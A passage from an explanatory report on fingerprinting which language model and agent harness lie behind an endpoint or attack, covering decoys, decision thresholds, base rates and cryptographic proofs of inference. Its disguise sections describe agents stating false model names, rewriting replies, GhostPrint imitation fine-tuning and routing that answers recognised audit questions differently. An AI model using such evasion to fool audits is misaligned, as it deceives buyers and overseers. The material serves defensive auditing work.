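In the main experiment, the text classifier was right only 54% of the time on the same decoy, even under familiar conditions, so 77% shouldn't be taken as its usual accuracy. This smaller test may have been easier because it had six models and one goal. The small drop between the two conditions is a more dependable result than the 77% figure.

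Pasquini and colleagues suggest accepting a stated name only when the defender has a text template for that model. This raised accuracy on agents that gave a false name from 8% to 79%. But none of the three false names belonged to a model with a template, so the rule could reject all of them. An attacker who chose the name of a model with a template would get past it. The rule also prevents the defender from naming a model they have never seen. It would be safer to compare the stated name with the text every time and withhold a verdict when the two clearly disagree. Instructing an agent to imitate another model's writing would be a harder test than having it give a false name.

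### Identifying the harness separately

A decoy can also prompt agents to name their harness, which they did correctly in 81% to 85% of runs. Asking for the harness has the same weakness as asking for the model, so Pasquini and colleagues built another decoy that identifies the harness from how it handles data and commands.

The decoy is made to look like a system for updating a fleet of computers. Its log contains three secrets, and the agent can use any one of them to continue. Some harnesses hide secrets before the model reads them, but they don't all hide the same ones.

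| Secret in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Shown | Masked | Shown | Shown |
| Two-part access token | Masked | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Three-part access token | Masked | Masked | Shown | Shown |

If the agent tries to log in with a shortened password, its harness must have masked the password, which points to OpenClaw. If the agent uses the complete three-part token, that rules out both Hermes Agent and OpenClaw. Masking can't distinguish between the remaining two harnesses, OpenCode and Claude Code, so the decoy needs other tests.

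The decoy takes 150 seconds to answer one request that should be quick. Some harnesses stop a command after a fixed time, while others leave it running and let the model do something else. The decoy records when the connection closes and whether other requests arrive in the meantime. It also gives the agent several computers to check. If the model asks for all the checks at once, one harness may send them together and another may wait for each answer before sending the next.

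Each test leaves a set of harnesses that could have produced the result, and the defender keeps only those that appear in every set. If masking leaves OpenCode and Claude Code, and the delayed request leaves Hermes Agent and Claude Code, only Claude Code remains. The researchers wrote the rules for matching results to harnesses from the source code or known defaults of about twenty harnesses before running the attacks, so the decoy can also point to a harness that wasn't in the experiment.

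The method named the right harness in 92% of runs: 87% for Hermes Agent and OpenClaw, 93% for OpenCode and 96% for Claude Code. In 44% of runs, there was evidence that only the harness could have produced, and the method was right in all of them. In another 47%, the correct verdict depended on weaker evidence that the model could also have caused. For example, a model can set its own time limit, or request one check at a time even when the harness could run several together. Three of the errors occurred when the model's choices made this weaker evidence misleading, and the others were in sessions too short to give a result.

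The influence of the model matters most for Claude Code. Only Claude-Opus-5 ran in it, and that model ran in no other harness, so a pattern in those runs could come from the model or the harness. The masking rules are fairly safe from this problem because they depend on the harness's code, but 59% of the Claude Code runs needed the weaker evidence. The 96% result would be more convincing if another model had also run in Claude Code. The same gap affects identifying the model, because the tests with an unfamiliar harness covered only the other three models and couldn't show whether Claude-Opus-5's writing is recognisable outside Claude Code.

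Even with this gap, a separate test for the harness makes the model easier to study. If an investigator establishes that two attacks used Hermes Agent, a change of harness can't explain differences in their commands or timing, though different instructions or goals still could. The investigator can also collect references in Hermes Agent alone. If the harness can't be identified, written answers are the better evidence, because they changed least when the harness changed.

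## Setting the decision rule and checking that it holds

All the methods described so far produce a score, such as a distance from a reference or a likelihood for each candidate. A decision rule turns that score into a verdict about a provider. The kettle shop, which buys GPT-5.4 through a relay, should fix its rule before it looks at any of the relay's answers. Otherwise it could choose a threshold, or a definition of cheating, to fit the result.

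### Stating the claim

The claim "This endpoint serves GPT-5.4" is too vague to test. It could mean that the endpoint runs the developer's exact weights, a compressed copy of them, or GPT-5.4 with the relay's own instructions added.

Richardeau and colleagues count all of these as different. Their random-sequence method, FLIPS, tries to identify an exact configuration because it is meant for regulators who want to know whether a deployed system still behaves as it did when it was assessed. A copyright investigator instead needs to recognize a stolen model even after the thief has fine-tuned it. LLMmap suits the investigator better because it usually identifies a copy with its refusals removed as the original model, which would be a serious error for a safety regulator.

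The shop should therefore list every model and setting that it would accept under the claim. Wang and colleagues, who developed LIDAR for coding agents, allow this set to contain one exact version or several documented aliases. The shop needs to decide whether to accept compressed weights, extra instructions and a fallback model for busy periods. It also needs a list of likely substitutes, such as cheaper models from the same developer. It should leave a few other models off that list to test whether its method recognises them as unfamiliar.

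### Collecting references and counting runs

The references should come from the same harness as the relay's answers, with the same system prompt, conversation history and sampling settings. Miao and colleagues measured how much a mismatch matters for their five multiple-choice questions. They changed the settings of honest endpoints for four models and compared the answers with references collected under the original settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits after small changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit. DeepSeek Flash almost never passed when given instructions such as to answer in lower case or in JSON. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after larger changes, including the addition of a neutral persona.

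If the shop can't reproduce the relay's conditions, it should test its method on known models in harnesses and tasks that it left out of training. Wang and colleagues did part of this when they chose LIDAR's features and settings using two harnesses, then applied them unchanged to a third. Accuracy was still 96%, though they used new references.

The amount of evidence depends on the number of independent runs. An agent may make 40 tool calls in one run, but an early decision, such as reading the tests first, affects many of the later ones. Statisticians correct for this with

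effective number of calls = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where N is the total number of calls, m is the number per run and ρ is the correlation between calls in the same run. Ten runs of 40 calls contain 400 calls. If ρ is 0.2, they are worth only 400/8.8, or about 45 independent ones. LIDAR avoids the problem by treating six whole runs as one sample.

### Choosing the threshold

The threshold must be set on runs that were not used to build the references. References fit the runs that produced them better than they fit new ones, so a threshold set on those runs will flag too many endpoints that do serve the advertised model.

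A simple approach is to run the official model 19 more times and flag the relay only if its score is further from the reference than all 19 new scores. If the relay serves the official model and the conditions match, all 20 scores come from the same source, and the relay's score has a one in 20 chance of being the furthest, so the false-positive rate is 5%.

A threshold for answering "unknown" is harder to set because it has to work on models that were not used to set it. Richardeau and colleagues left out some of their known configurations in turn and treated them as unknown. They set the threshold to flag half of these, but it flagged only 41% of the configurations that really were unknown. Most of those closely resembled a known configuration, and for 91% of their samples, the best match differed from the true configuration in only one respect, such as the system prompt. Detection improved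 from an AUC of 0.69 to 0.85 when every unknown configuration differed from every known one in at least two respects.

Wang and colleagues had 24 models, 16 of which were on the list. They used four unlisted models to develop the detector for unlisted models and kept the other four for the final test. They also used separate runs to fit the references, fit the detector and set the threshold.

Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to how a method performs at a strict threshold. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called LeaFBench for *SoK*, their survey of fingerprinting methods. It contains seven open models and their variants, 149 in all. Some variants are fine-tuned or quantised, and others run with a system prompt or retrieved text. The task is to decide whether a suspect model derives from a given source model.

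Four methods that use only replies, including LLMmap and MET, were right 82% to 89% of the time. Always answering "not derived" would be right about 86% of the time if the seven families are similar in size, because only about one pair in seven would be a true match. At a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, the four methods detected only 23% to 36% of the derived models, while two methods that use the weights directly detected 94% and 99%.

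The AUC can also mislead a buyer who needs few false alarms. TRAP, which uses optimised strings of characters as questions, had the highest AUC of the four (0.71, against 0.65 for MET), but at a 1% false positive rate it detected only 23% of derived models, while MET detected 36%.

LeaFBench is harder than the shop's task in one way, because a method has to recognise a model after fine-tuning. MET is designed to detect such changes, so part of its low score comes from a different definition of "the same model". The benchmark's source models also have at most 14 billion parameters, which is small. LeaFBench is still good evidence that reply-based methods can't reliably trace a modified model to its origin.

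### Three verdicts

With a list of accepted models and a threshold, the shop can use the three verdicts that Wang and colleagues define.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Supports the claim | The best match passes the threshold, and the claim allows that model |
| Contradicts the claim | The best match passes the threshold, but the claim doesn't allow that model |
| Unknown | The best match doesn't pass the threshold |

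LIDAR correctly named and accepted 71% to 76% of samples from listed models, and wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of samples from unlisted ones. When Wang and colleagues gave the detector more of the calibration data and left less for setting the threshold, wrong acceptances fell to 2.5%, but correct identifications fell to 59%. The wrong-acceptance rates come from only four unlisted models, so they could be quite different for other substitutes, no matter how many times each of the four ran.

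If an unlisted model passes the threshold, the verdict about the relay can still be correct. When LIDAR misidentifies the unlisted model as a model other than GPT-5.4, the verdict is "contradicts the claim", which is true. The error helps a dishonest relay only when LIDAR misidentifies the substitute as GPT-5.4, which is most likely if the two models are closely related.

A two-sample test such as MET needs extra steps to give three verdicts. A pass supports the claim only if the shop has checked that the test catches the likely substitutes. A failure contradicts the claim only if the shop has ruled out other causes. The case is stronger if another model fits the answers better. Any other result should count as unknown.

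### How likely a flagged provider is to have cheated

The probability that a flagged provider has substituted a model depends on the base rate (the share of all endpoints with a substituted model) as well as the false-positive rate, so a 5% false-positive rate doesn't mean that this probability is 95%.

Suppose that 10% of endpoints do so, and the shop's test has the error rates that Tian measured for LINEUP, with 81% detection and 5.6% false positives. Out of 1,000 endpoints, 100 substitute a model and the test flags 81 of them. It also flags about 50 of the 900 honest ones. A flagged endpoint is therefore guilty in 81 cases out of 131, or 62%. In general,

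P(guilty if flagged) = bd / [bd + (1 − b)f],

where b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate.

At the 67% false-positive rate that MET had in the hidden-prompt experiment, the test would flag 603 of the 900 honest endpoints. Even if it also flagged all 100 dishonest ones, only 14% of the flagged endpoints would be dishonest.

| Base rate | 81% detection, 5.6% false positives | 100% detection, 67% false positives |
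|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 1% |
| 10% | 62% | 14% |
| 50% | 94% | 60% |

Only about 10% of the test samples in FLIPS came from unlisted configurations. FLIPS wrongly flagged about 15% of the samples from listed configurations, and because these were much more common, only 23% of its flags were correct.

A pass can also be weak evidence. On LeaFBench, MET detected 36% of substitutes with 1% false positives. If 10% of endpoints serve a substitute, an endpoint flagged by a test with those rates has an 80% chance of serving one. An endpoint that passes still has a 7% chance, not much lower than the 10% before the test.

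Repeating the audit helps if its errors are random. With LINEUP's error rates, a second independent flag would raise the probability of guilt from 62% to 96%. But if the relay adds a hidden prompt to every request, the same false alarm will probably occur both times, and the second audit adds almost nothing. A second test that uses different evidence is better, such as testing knowledge of obscure facts after running a writing classifier.

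Nobody knows the true base rate. The share of endpoints that fail an audit includes false alarms and leaves out missed substitutes, but an auditor can correct for both:

b = (share flagged − f) / (d − f).

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, 45.8% of the endpoints tested failed. Its researchers measured a 3% false-positive rate and 95% detection on their own endpoints, and correcting for these gives a rate of 47%. If instructions added by the relays raised the false-positive rate to 30%, the corrected rate would be only 24%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the false-positive rate for honest relays, which nobody has measured.

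### How many honest runs the test needs

The false-positive rate in these calculations is an estimate, often from a small sample. AgentProv's one false positive in 15 honest cases is compatible with a true rate as high as 32%, because at that rate 2.5% of samples of 15 would contain at most one false positive. The same reasoning gives a lower limit of 0.2%.

At a 10% base rate and 81% detection, a flag would be correct 98% of the time at the low end of this range and 22% at the high end. Tian's figure for LINEUP is more precise because it comes from 160 honest conversations. If those conversations are independent, the false-positive rate is between about 2.6% and 10.4%, and the 62% in the example could be between 46% and 78%.

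To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 5%, the shop needs at least 59 independent honest runs with no false alarms. The runs should cover the kinds of prompts and settings an honest relay might use, because 59 runs under one configuration would not establish the false-positive rate under others.

### Real differences with other causes

A test may reject an endpoint that serves the claimed model even when there is no hidden prompt, because compressed weights, a different message format, a version update and the serving software or hardware can also change the answers.

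Classifiers often can't detect quantisation. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* trained classifiers to distinguish four open models from their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 replies from each version. Accuracy was between 49% and 52%, no better than guessing. Standard benchmarks were little help either, as Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge and its 8-bit copy 77.8%. Heavier compression is easier to detect. FLIPS recognised 87% of samples from 4-bit versions and 61% from 8-bit ones, when both ran at temperature 1 without a system prompt.

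The serving system's effect is more surprising, since the weights are identical. Computers round numbers after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Serving programs and graphics processors (GPUs) order these steps differently, and the small errors add up over billions of operations. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "yes" was 38% on one system, 50% on another and 56% on a third, a difference that can reverse the answer at temperature zero.

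They built 30 systems from four serving programs, six attention backends (the code that runs one of the model's main calculations) and three types of GPU. Their questions included close yes-or-no decisions and requests to repeat a sentence 100 times. A classifier then identified each component from the replies. The table gives the average over three small open models.

| Component | Guessing | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.9 |
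|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving program | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% |
| Attention backend | 17% | 100% | 71% | 46% |
| GPU type | 33% | 100% | 78% | 58% |

These questions were chosen to expose tiny differences, and a question with one answer that is far more likely than the others is probably much less sensitive. An auditor who only wants to identify the model should therefore avoid questions with nearly tied answers and not rely on exact comparisons at temperature zero. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B were each tested on 100 questions, and the replies from commercial services never exactly matched those from local copies, even though the software always picked the most likely token.

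Wimbauer and colleagues' method for identifying the serving system requires the model and system prompt to be known already, so the auditor can't use it first and then correct for the serving system. The method also works poorly when the temperature is unknown. Its accuracy for the serving program fell to between 38% and 49% when the references came from a different temperature. With an open model, though, the auditor can run the claimed weights on several systems. If one reproduces the endpoint's unusual answers, that is good evidence for the claim.

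| Possible cause | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Quantised weights | Run 8-bit and 4-bit copies and see whether one matches better than the original |
| Chat template (the markers that separate instructions, user messages and replies) or hidden prompt | Compare reported and expected token counts, then repeat the reference runs with the suspected format or prompt |
| Version update | Sample the official service again and compare it with its own earlier answers |
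| Serving program or hardware | Run the same weights on several systems and measure how much they differ |
| Temperature or output limit | Ask the provider for its settings and repeat the reference runs with them |

Most of these checks require the model's weights. For a closed model like GPT-5.4, the shop can resample the official service and change the prompt or settings, but it can't make a compressed copy or choose the GPU. If the relay's operator won't explain a difference, the shop may have to leave the model as "unknown".

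Token probabilities can sometimes provide stronger evidence than text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that they are very sensitive to the model's weights but also vary a little with software and hardware. Checking them against a model requires a local copy of it and a provider that returns the probabilities, and many providers return only a few or none. The paper concludes that no existing software method works reliably for every service against a provider determined to cheat.

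### Sessions that use several models

So far, the shop has assumed that one model produces all the output. A harness may instead use a strong model to plan, a cheaper one to summarise long tool results and a third to read images. The claim then has to specify which model should handle which step. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, a single call to a model outside the accepted set breaches the claim. A product that openly switches between models therefore needs a separate accepted set for each role.

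Combining all of an agent's output can hide a substitute model. Shao and colleagues point out that the other models dilute the substitute's fingerprint and that its share of the work can change with the task. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a quantised copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 20% of an endpoint's replies, and MET flagged that endpoint about as often as it would flag an honest one.

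Miao and colleagues estimate how much of the traffic goes to a second model. Suppose the claimed model answers red 80% of the time and the substitute 20%. If a share π of requests goes to the substitute, the expected share of red answers is

(1 − π) × 0.8 + π × 0.2.

If half the answers are red, it could mean that π is 0.5 or that a single third model answers red half the time, so the auditor needs to ask several questions. Miao and colleagues try every candidate substitute with every possible value of π and keep the combination that makes the observed answers most likely.

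In simulations with 16 models and an even split, the typical error in the estimated share was 6 percentage points with 250 requests and 3 points with 1,000. The simulated answers came from the same stored samples that served as references, so the prompt and settings always matched. Every request also had the same chance of going to the substitute. That isn't true of an agent that sends all its summaries to one model and all its planning to another, and questions typed into a chat window may reach only one of them.

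When the log separates the steps, a better approach is to group them by type and compare each group with references for the same type of step. The shop could then reach one verdict for planning and another for summaries. Each group would have less evidence than the whole session, so more verdicts would probably be "unknown". Nobody seems to have tested this approach. Wang and colleagues leave agents that use several models to future work, and Richardeau and colleagues expect that ordinary text questions can still identify such agents but didn't test this.

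## Checking for deliberate disguise, and using planted marks or cryptographic proof

Hidden prompts, version updates and rounding differences can make an endpoint fail a test even when its operator is honest, and an auditor can often correct for them by matching the conditions. Some operators change the evidence on purpose. The kettle shop might want to hide from attackers which model runs Ada, while a relay's operator might want to pass off a cheap model as GPT-5.4. The relay's task is harder because it has to reproduce another model's pattern, while the shop only has to remove a recognisable one.

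### Rewriting replies to hide the model

Telling an agent to give a false name, as in the Shibboleth tests, barely changes how it writes. Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025), in *Attacks & Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, tried a stronger disguise by passing the replies of nine small open models through a second model told to reword them and filter out sensitive information.

Without the filter, LLMmap identified eight of the nine models correctly in all 20 trials and the ninth in 18. With the most effective of the seven filter prompts, it was right in 24.4% of trials overall, and in 5% to 45% depending on the model. It named the rewriting model in another 17.2% of trials, so most of its answers named neither the original model nor the rewriting model.

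The rewritten replies had an average cosine similarity of 0.956 to the originals, which Kurian and colleagues take as evidence that rewriting preserved the meaning. That measure could easily miss a small but serious error, such as a refund of £43 instead of £34.

The filter would probably work less well against an auditor who expected it. LLMmap hadn't been trained on rewritten replies, whereas Sun and colleagues' classifier had been, and it still recognised most paraphrased replies. A filter also can't reword a tool call or a one-word answer without changing what the agent does or says.

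### Training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one

Rewriting is a poor way to imitate a particular model. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) tried to use it to pass a small model off as a larger one, and LLMmap accepted the false identity in 0% to 40% of trials.

Their own attack, GhostPrint, fine-tunes the small model on the large model's replies to the kind of questions an auditor asks. It uses LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The attacker knows how the auditor's test works and what kind of questions it uses, but not the exact questions.

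The table shows how often each model passed as the large one, for three pairs from the Gemma, Qwen2 and Phi-3 families.

| Test and pair | Small model | Small model after GhostPrint | Real large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap, Gemma | 12% | 95% | 92% |
| LLMmap, Qwen2 | 4% | 76% | 81% |
| LLMmap, Phi-3 | 6% | 80% | 91% |
| Writing classifier, Gemma | 7% | 59% | 99% |
| Writing classifier, Qwen2 | 7% | 71% | 99% |
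| Writing classifier, Phi-3 | 29% | 64% | 77% |
| MET, Gemma | 7% | 23% | 100% |
| MET, Qwen2 | 33% | 40% | 97% |
| MET, Phi-3 | 43% | 60% | 97% |

GhostPrint clearly defeats LLMmap within a model family. The evidence that it defeats MET is much weaker. All the MET figures are multiples of one thirtieth, so they may come from 30 trials each. If so, the rise from 33% to 40% for Qwen2 would be two extra passes. MET also accepted the untouched Qwen2 and Phi-3 small models surprisingly often.

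When a model was fine-tuned to imitate one from another family, LLMmap accepted the impostor in 0% and 6% of trials, but the writing classifier accepted it in 95% and 97%, more often than when both models came from the same family. This classifier only had to tell the two models apart, so between families it could probably rely on a few obvious differences, which fine-tuning then removed.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why a little training can be enough. Consider one layer of the network, and let R be the difference between the large model's weights and the small model's. A LoRA add-on of rank r can correct that difference in at most r directions. The smallest average squared error it can achieve on the auditor's questions is at most

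‖R‖² (λᵣ₊₁ + λᵣ₊₂ + …),

where ‖R‖ is the size of the difference and the λ values measure how much the questions vary, inside the model, along each direction in descending order. If the questions vary in only r directions, the sum is zero and the imitation of that layer can be perfect. "Which model is this?" with a series of different openings gives very little variation. Over all possible inputs, some error always remains if r is smaller than the difference in rank between the two models' weights. The result covers a single layer, though, and an error greater than zero may still be too small for an auditor to detect.

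The largest model that GhostPrint imitated had 14 billion parameters, so its success against a frontier model is unknown.

### How an auditor can respond

Deliberate disguise should leave a different pattern from accidental differences. A hidden prompt affects every request, whether or not it looks like a test. A provider that tries to recognise tests will behave like the claimed model on well-known questions and like another model the rest of the time. An auditor can send both published and private questions, then compare the answers to each set with the official service's. If only the published set matches, that is a reason for suspicion but not proof, because some questions are more sensitive to prompts than others.

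GhostPrint tests a simple version of this kind of cheating, in which a detector sends recognised test questions to the large model and everything else to the small one. Under LLMmap, this raised the pass rate from 4–12% to 35–70%. It made no difference to the writing classifier, which uses everyday chat requests that the detector couldn't pick out.

Ordinary-looking requests are therefore a good defence against selective routing, and White and colleagues' customer conversations show that a model can write them automatically. Each request usually provides less evidence, so the auditor needs more of them. They also don't protect against a provider that sends a random share of all traffic to a cheaper model, or one that has fine-tuned its substitute on everyday chat, as GhostPrint did.

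Asking fewer questions also gives an operator less to notice. Kurian and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose three questions from a pool of 50. With those three, they identified the model in 169 of 180 trials, compared with 148 using three random questions. One model, SmolLM2, accounted for eight of the 21 extra successes. The references and tests varied only the temperature and a repetition penalty, so the three questions might do worse under an unfamiliar system prompt.

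Private questions help most when they differ in kind from the published ones. AgentProv caught a fine-tuned imitator by testing it on tool choices it hadn't been trained on, but GhostPrint's imitators still passed when the questions were new but similar to their training questions. Rewording a known test is not enough if the provider can guess what sort of test to expect. Private questions also become less useful each time they are used, because the provider can log them.

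Combining different kinds of evidence makes imitation even harder, but it also makes the real model more likely to fail. Zhang and colleagues trained add-ons for all three tests and joined them in one model, which passed LLMmap 77% to 86% of the time, the writing classifier 51% to 58% and MET 17% to 53%. If the three results were independent, it would pass all of them only 8% to 21% of the time. By the same calculation, the real large model would fail at least one test 9% to 32% of the time. An auditor who requires a pass on every test has to loosen the individual thresholds, or many honest providers will fail.

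Testing a model's ability also helps, because GhostPrint changes how a model sounds but adds almost nothing to what it can do. After the training, the small Gemma model solved 9% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the model it imitated solved 50%. The gap was only about 8 percentage points for Phi-3, so this test also becomes less useful as the substitute gets more capable.

### Secret questions planted by the model's owner

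A model's owner has more options than a customer, because the owner can prepare the model before anyone else has it. For example, the owner can train it to give a particular answer to a secret question. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) did this with question-and-answer pairs that still worked after later fine-tuning. Only the exact question triggered the planted answer, which makes the pair hard for others to discover.

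Chain and Hash, a method that Mark Russinovich and Ahmed Salem of Microsoft published in 2024, adds protection against false claims of ownership. The owner writes a set of questions and a list of possible answers, then uses a cryptographic hash of the whole set to pick the answer to each question. A hash turns any text into a number that nobody can control. Changing one question changes the required answer to all of them, so a rival can't look for odd answers that a model already gives and present them as planted. With a list of 256 answers, an unrelated model would give the required answers to two given questions about once in 65,536 attempts.

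The owner trains the model on these pairs under many system prompts, because even a harmless instruction like "answer cheerfully" could change the wording enough to lose the planted answer. This makes Chain and Hash better suited to agents than a method trained without system prompts, but training can't cover every prompt an operator might write.

*ImF* (2025), which proposes a competing method, tested both earlier ones on eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. One test used an attack called GRI, which redirects the model's answer towards something more natural for the question. GRI doesn't change the model's weights, so it is the closest of these tests to a hostile system prompt.

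| Change to the model or its answers | Instructional Fingerprinting | Chain and Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% on all eight | 90–100% on six, 10% and 20% on the other two |
| GRI | 0% on all eight | 100% on seven, 80% on the other |
| Fine-tuning and GRI | 0% on all eight | 0–100%, average 58% |
| Merging with another model | 100% on six, 0% on two | 100% on five, 0% on three |

The figures are the share of planted questions that still got the planted answer. They come from a competitor's tests on very small models, so the exact values may not carry over. But the difference under GRI is large enough to suggest that Chain and Hash is much better at resisting interference when the model answers.

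Planting the pairs requires control of training, but anyone who knows a pair can check it by asking the question and reading the reply. The kettle shop could check its relay this way only if OpenAI had planted such pairs and was willing to reveal some. Once the relay had seen a question, it could store the right answer for next time. A mark shared by a model and its descendants also can't distinguish between them, so it is little help to a buyer who paid for one version.

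### Probes built from a model the owner holds

LLMPrint, the method in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), fingerprints a model without modifying it. The owner starts with a request to output a random word and searches for extra text that makes the model consistently prefer one word of a chosen pair over the other. The owner builds a few hundred of these prompts, sends them to a suspect model, and counts how many of its preferences differ from the original model's.

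The search needs the original weights, but the check can work from the suspect's text alone. Repeated sampling can increase false positives because it gives unrelated models more opportunities to match by accident. The false-positive rate reached 9.3% with the sampling setting at 200.

LLMPrint is designed to recognise a model after further training or quantization has changed its weights. In an agent, the text around the probe changes too. A system prompt could disturb LLMPrint's probes more than it would disturb ordinary questions, because the search tunes each probe to the model's response to one exact input. TRAP, which also uses optimised strings, missed most derived models on LeaFBench, where some of the variants had system prompts or retrieved text. Model owners should measure LLMPrint's error rates under several realistic prompts before using it on agents.

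### Marks in an agent's choice of actions

An agent can often choose between equally good actions, such as which of two files to read first. An agent watermark uses a secret key to mark some of the options at each step, and the software that selects the agent's actions slightly favours the marked ones. Someone with the key and the action log can then count how often the agent took a marked option.

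Suppose the key marks half the options at each step. Over 100 steps, an agent without the watermark would take a marked option about 50 times, while a watermarked one might do so 70 times. An agent without the watermark would reach 70 or more in only about 4 of every 100,000 such runs. With ten steps, seven marked choices would be weak evidence, because chance produces seven or more 17% of the time.

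The key has to mark different options from step to step. *BiasBusters* showed that models strongly prefer some tools, so if a fixed key happened to mark a model's preferred tool, the test would detect a watermark where there was none.

Changing the system prompt doesn't turn off a bias that the software applies after the model has scored the possible actions. But a prompt that dictates which tools to use and in what order leaves few equivalent choices for the bias to affect, so the auditor needs a much longer log. A harness can also reorder or drop actions before they reach the log.

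A watermark added by the harness stays when the operator replaces the model, so it identifies the operator's product. Only a watermark added by the model's provider is evidence about the model, and even that can't distinguish the model from a cheaper one if the provider puts the same mark on both.

### Proving which weights produced a reply

All of these methods infer the model from its behaviour. Cryptography is more direct, because it lets the provider prove that a particular set of weights produced a particular reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve, built with researchers from MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and the company StarkWare. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that someone carried out a computation correctly. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the computation or seeing its private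 data.

The provider first publishes a commitment, a small file tied mathematically to the model's weights. Changing the weights would require a new commitment. For each request, the provider produces a proof that the committed weights generated the reply, and the customer checks the proof against the commitment. A relay could pass such a proof along but couldn't forge one for a reply from a cheaper model.

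*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the costs for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token.

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Commitment that the customer downloads | 6.5 MB |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU |
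| Proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |
| Overhead compared with ordinary serving | About 72 times per GPU, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

This is a large improvement. Earlier in 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* put the best zero-knowledge methods at thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cited times of hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters.

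A 72-fold overhead is still too much for every reply, especially in an agent that calls its model dozens of times per task. The Claude Code system prompt alone, at 6,651 tokens, would take about a minute to prove at the reported speed. Buyers could instead ask for proofs of a random sample of replies. If a relay substitutes 10% of its replies, checking 30 random ones would expose it 96% of the time, because the chance that all 30 are genuine is 0.9³⁰, or 4%. AgentProv would need more than a thousand times as many requests to detect the same rate of substitution for GPT-4o. Proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to the total computation. Sampling works only if the relay can't predict which replies the buyer will choose, and if the buyer treats a refusal as a failure.

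The team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that an honest proof always passes, that a false one can't, and that the proof doesn't leak private data. A slow verifier written in Lean accepts only statements that the second theorem covers, and it agreed with the fast everyday verifier on every test proof. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

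A valid proof identifies the model's weights rather than its product name. Anyone who has an open model's weights can compute the commitment to them. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI would have to publish the commitment and run the prover, so the kettle shop can't get this evidence by itself. A proof exposes a hidden system prompt only if the statement it proves includes the full input.

### Cheaper evidence from hardware and signed records

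*TOPLOC* needs much less computation. The provider sends a compact hash of the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token. A checker with the same weights recomputes the activations and compares them with the hash. The hash tolerates small rounding differences between GPUs, and in the paper's own tests the method caught every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. Most customers of closed models can't run this check because they don't have the weights.

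Trusted hardware avoids this. A protected area of the chip measures the software it is running and signs the result, so a customer can check that the expected code and model are in place. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports that NVIDIA's version slows performance only minimally, but notes that the customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. Standards for this kind of evidence are at an early stage. The draft *AIR v1* (2026) would tie together the model, its input and output, and the state of the machine in one record per request. Kovacs (2026), in *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation*, reports that AMD, Intel, Microsoft and two other organisations developed a standard for evidence from running agents.

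A plain signature adds the least overhead but provides the weakest evidence. *AEX* (2026) extends existing services with a signed record that links a customer's request to the response. The customer can then detect changes made after signing, but must still trust the signer about which model ran.

### Checking the provider through a relay

*TrustedARI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) targets the kettle shop's problem, a relay that may forward requests to the wrong place. Websites prove their identity when a browser opens a secure connection, but an ordinary relay connects to OpenAI itself, so the shop never sees that proof. In TrustedARI, the agent and the relay open the connection together, as if they were one client.

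The agent and the relay each hold part of the key needed to encrypt requests, so neither can send one alone. The agent first checks the provider's identity. The two then assemble the request together, without revealing the prompt to the relay or the relay's access key to the agent. The relay gives only the agent its share of the key that decrypts the response, and the agent decrypts the full reply. To bill the customer, the relay receives the token count and a proof that the count matches the encrypted response.

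Assembling the request adds 0.19 seconds (14.29%) and 0.58 MB of traffic (1.36%), which Li and colleagues call negligible. Those percentages imply a base of about 1.3 seconds and 43 MB, so the whole exchange may use much more time and traffic than this step adds. TrustedARI is much easier to adopt than FlashProve for a closed model because the provider doesn't have to change anything.

A successful check shows only that the reply came unchanged from OpenAI's servers. TrustedARI assumes that OpenAI is honest about the model it runs there. It also assumes that the relay follows the protocol, though the relay may try to profit from its choice of inputs. The design would need further defences against a relay that breaks the protocol in arbitrary ways.

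### Why a proof can't separate the model's words from a tool's

Suppose every call behind Ada's reply to Maria came with a valid proof. The proof would cover "£34.00", because the model generated those characters, but it wouldn't show that the amount came from the order database. Copying a figure from a tool result is the same kind of computation as making one up. If the harness had put a false amount into the context, the model would have repeated it and the proof would still be valid.

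The proof also covers only the model's output. The message Maria received includes the harness's footer, so it doesn't match the proven text exactly. She would need the original output to check the proof.

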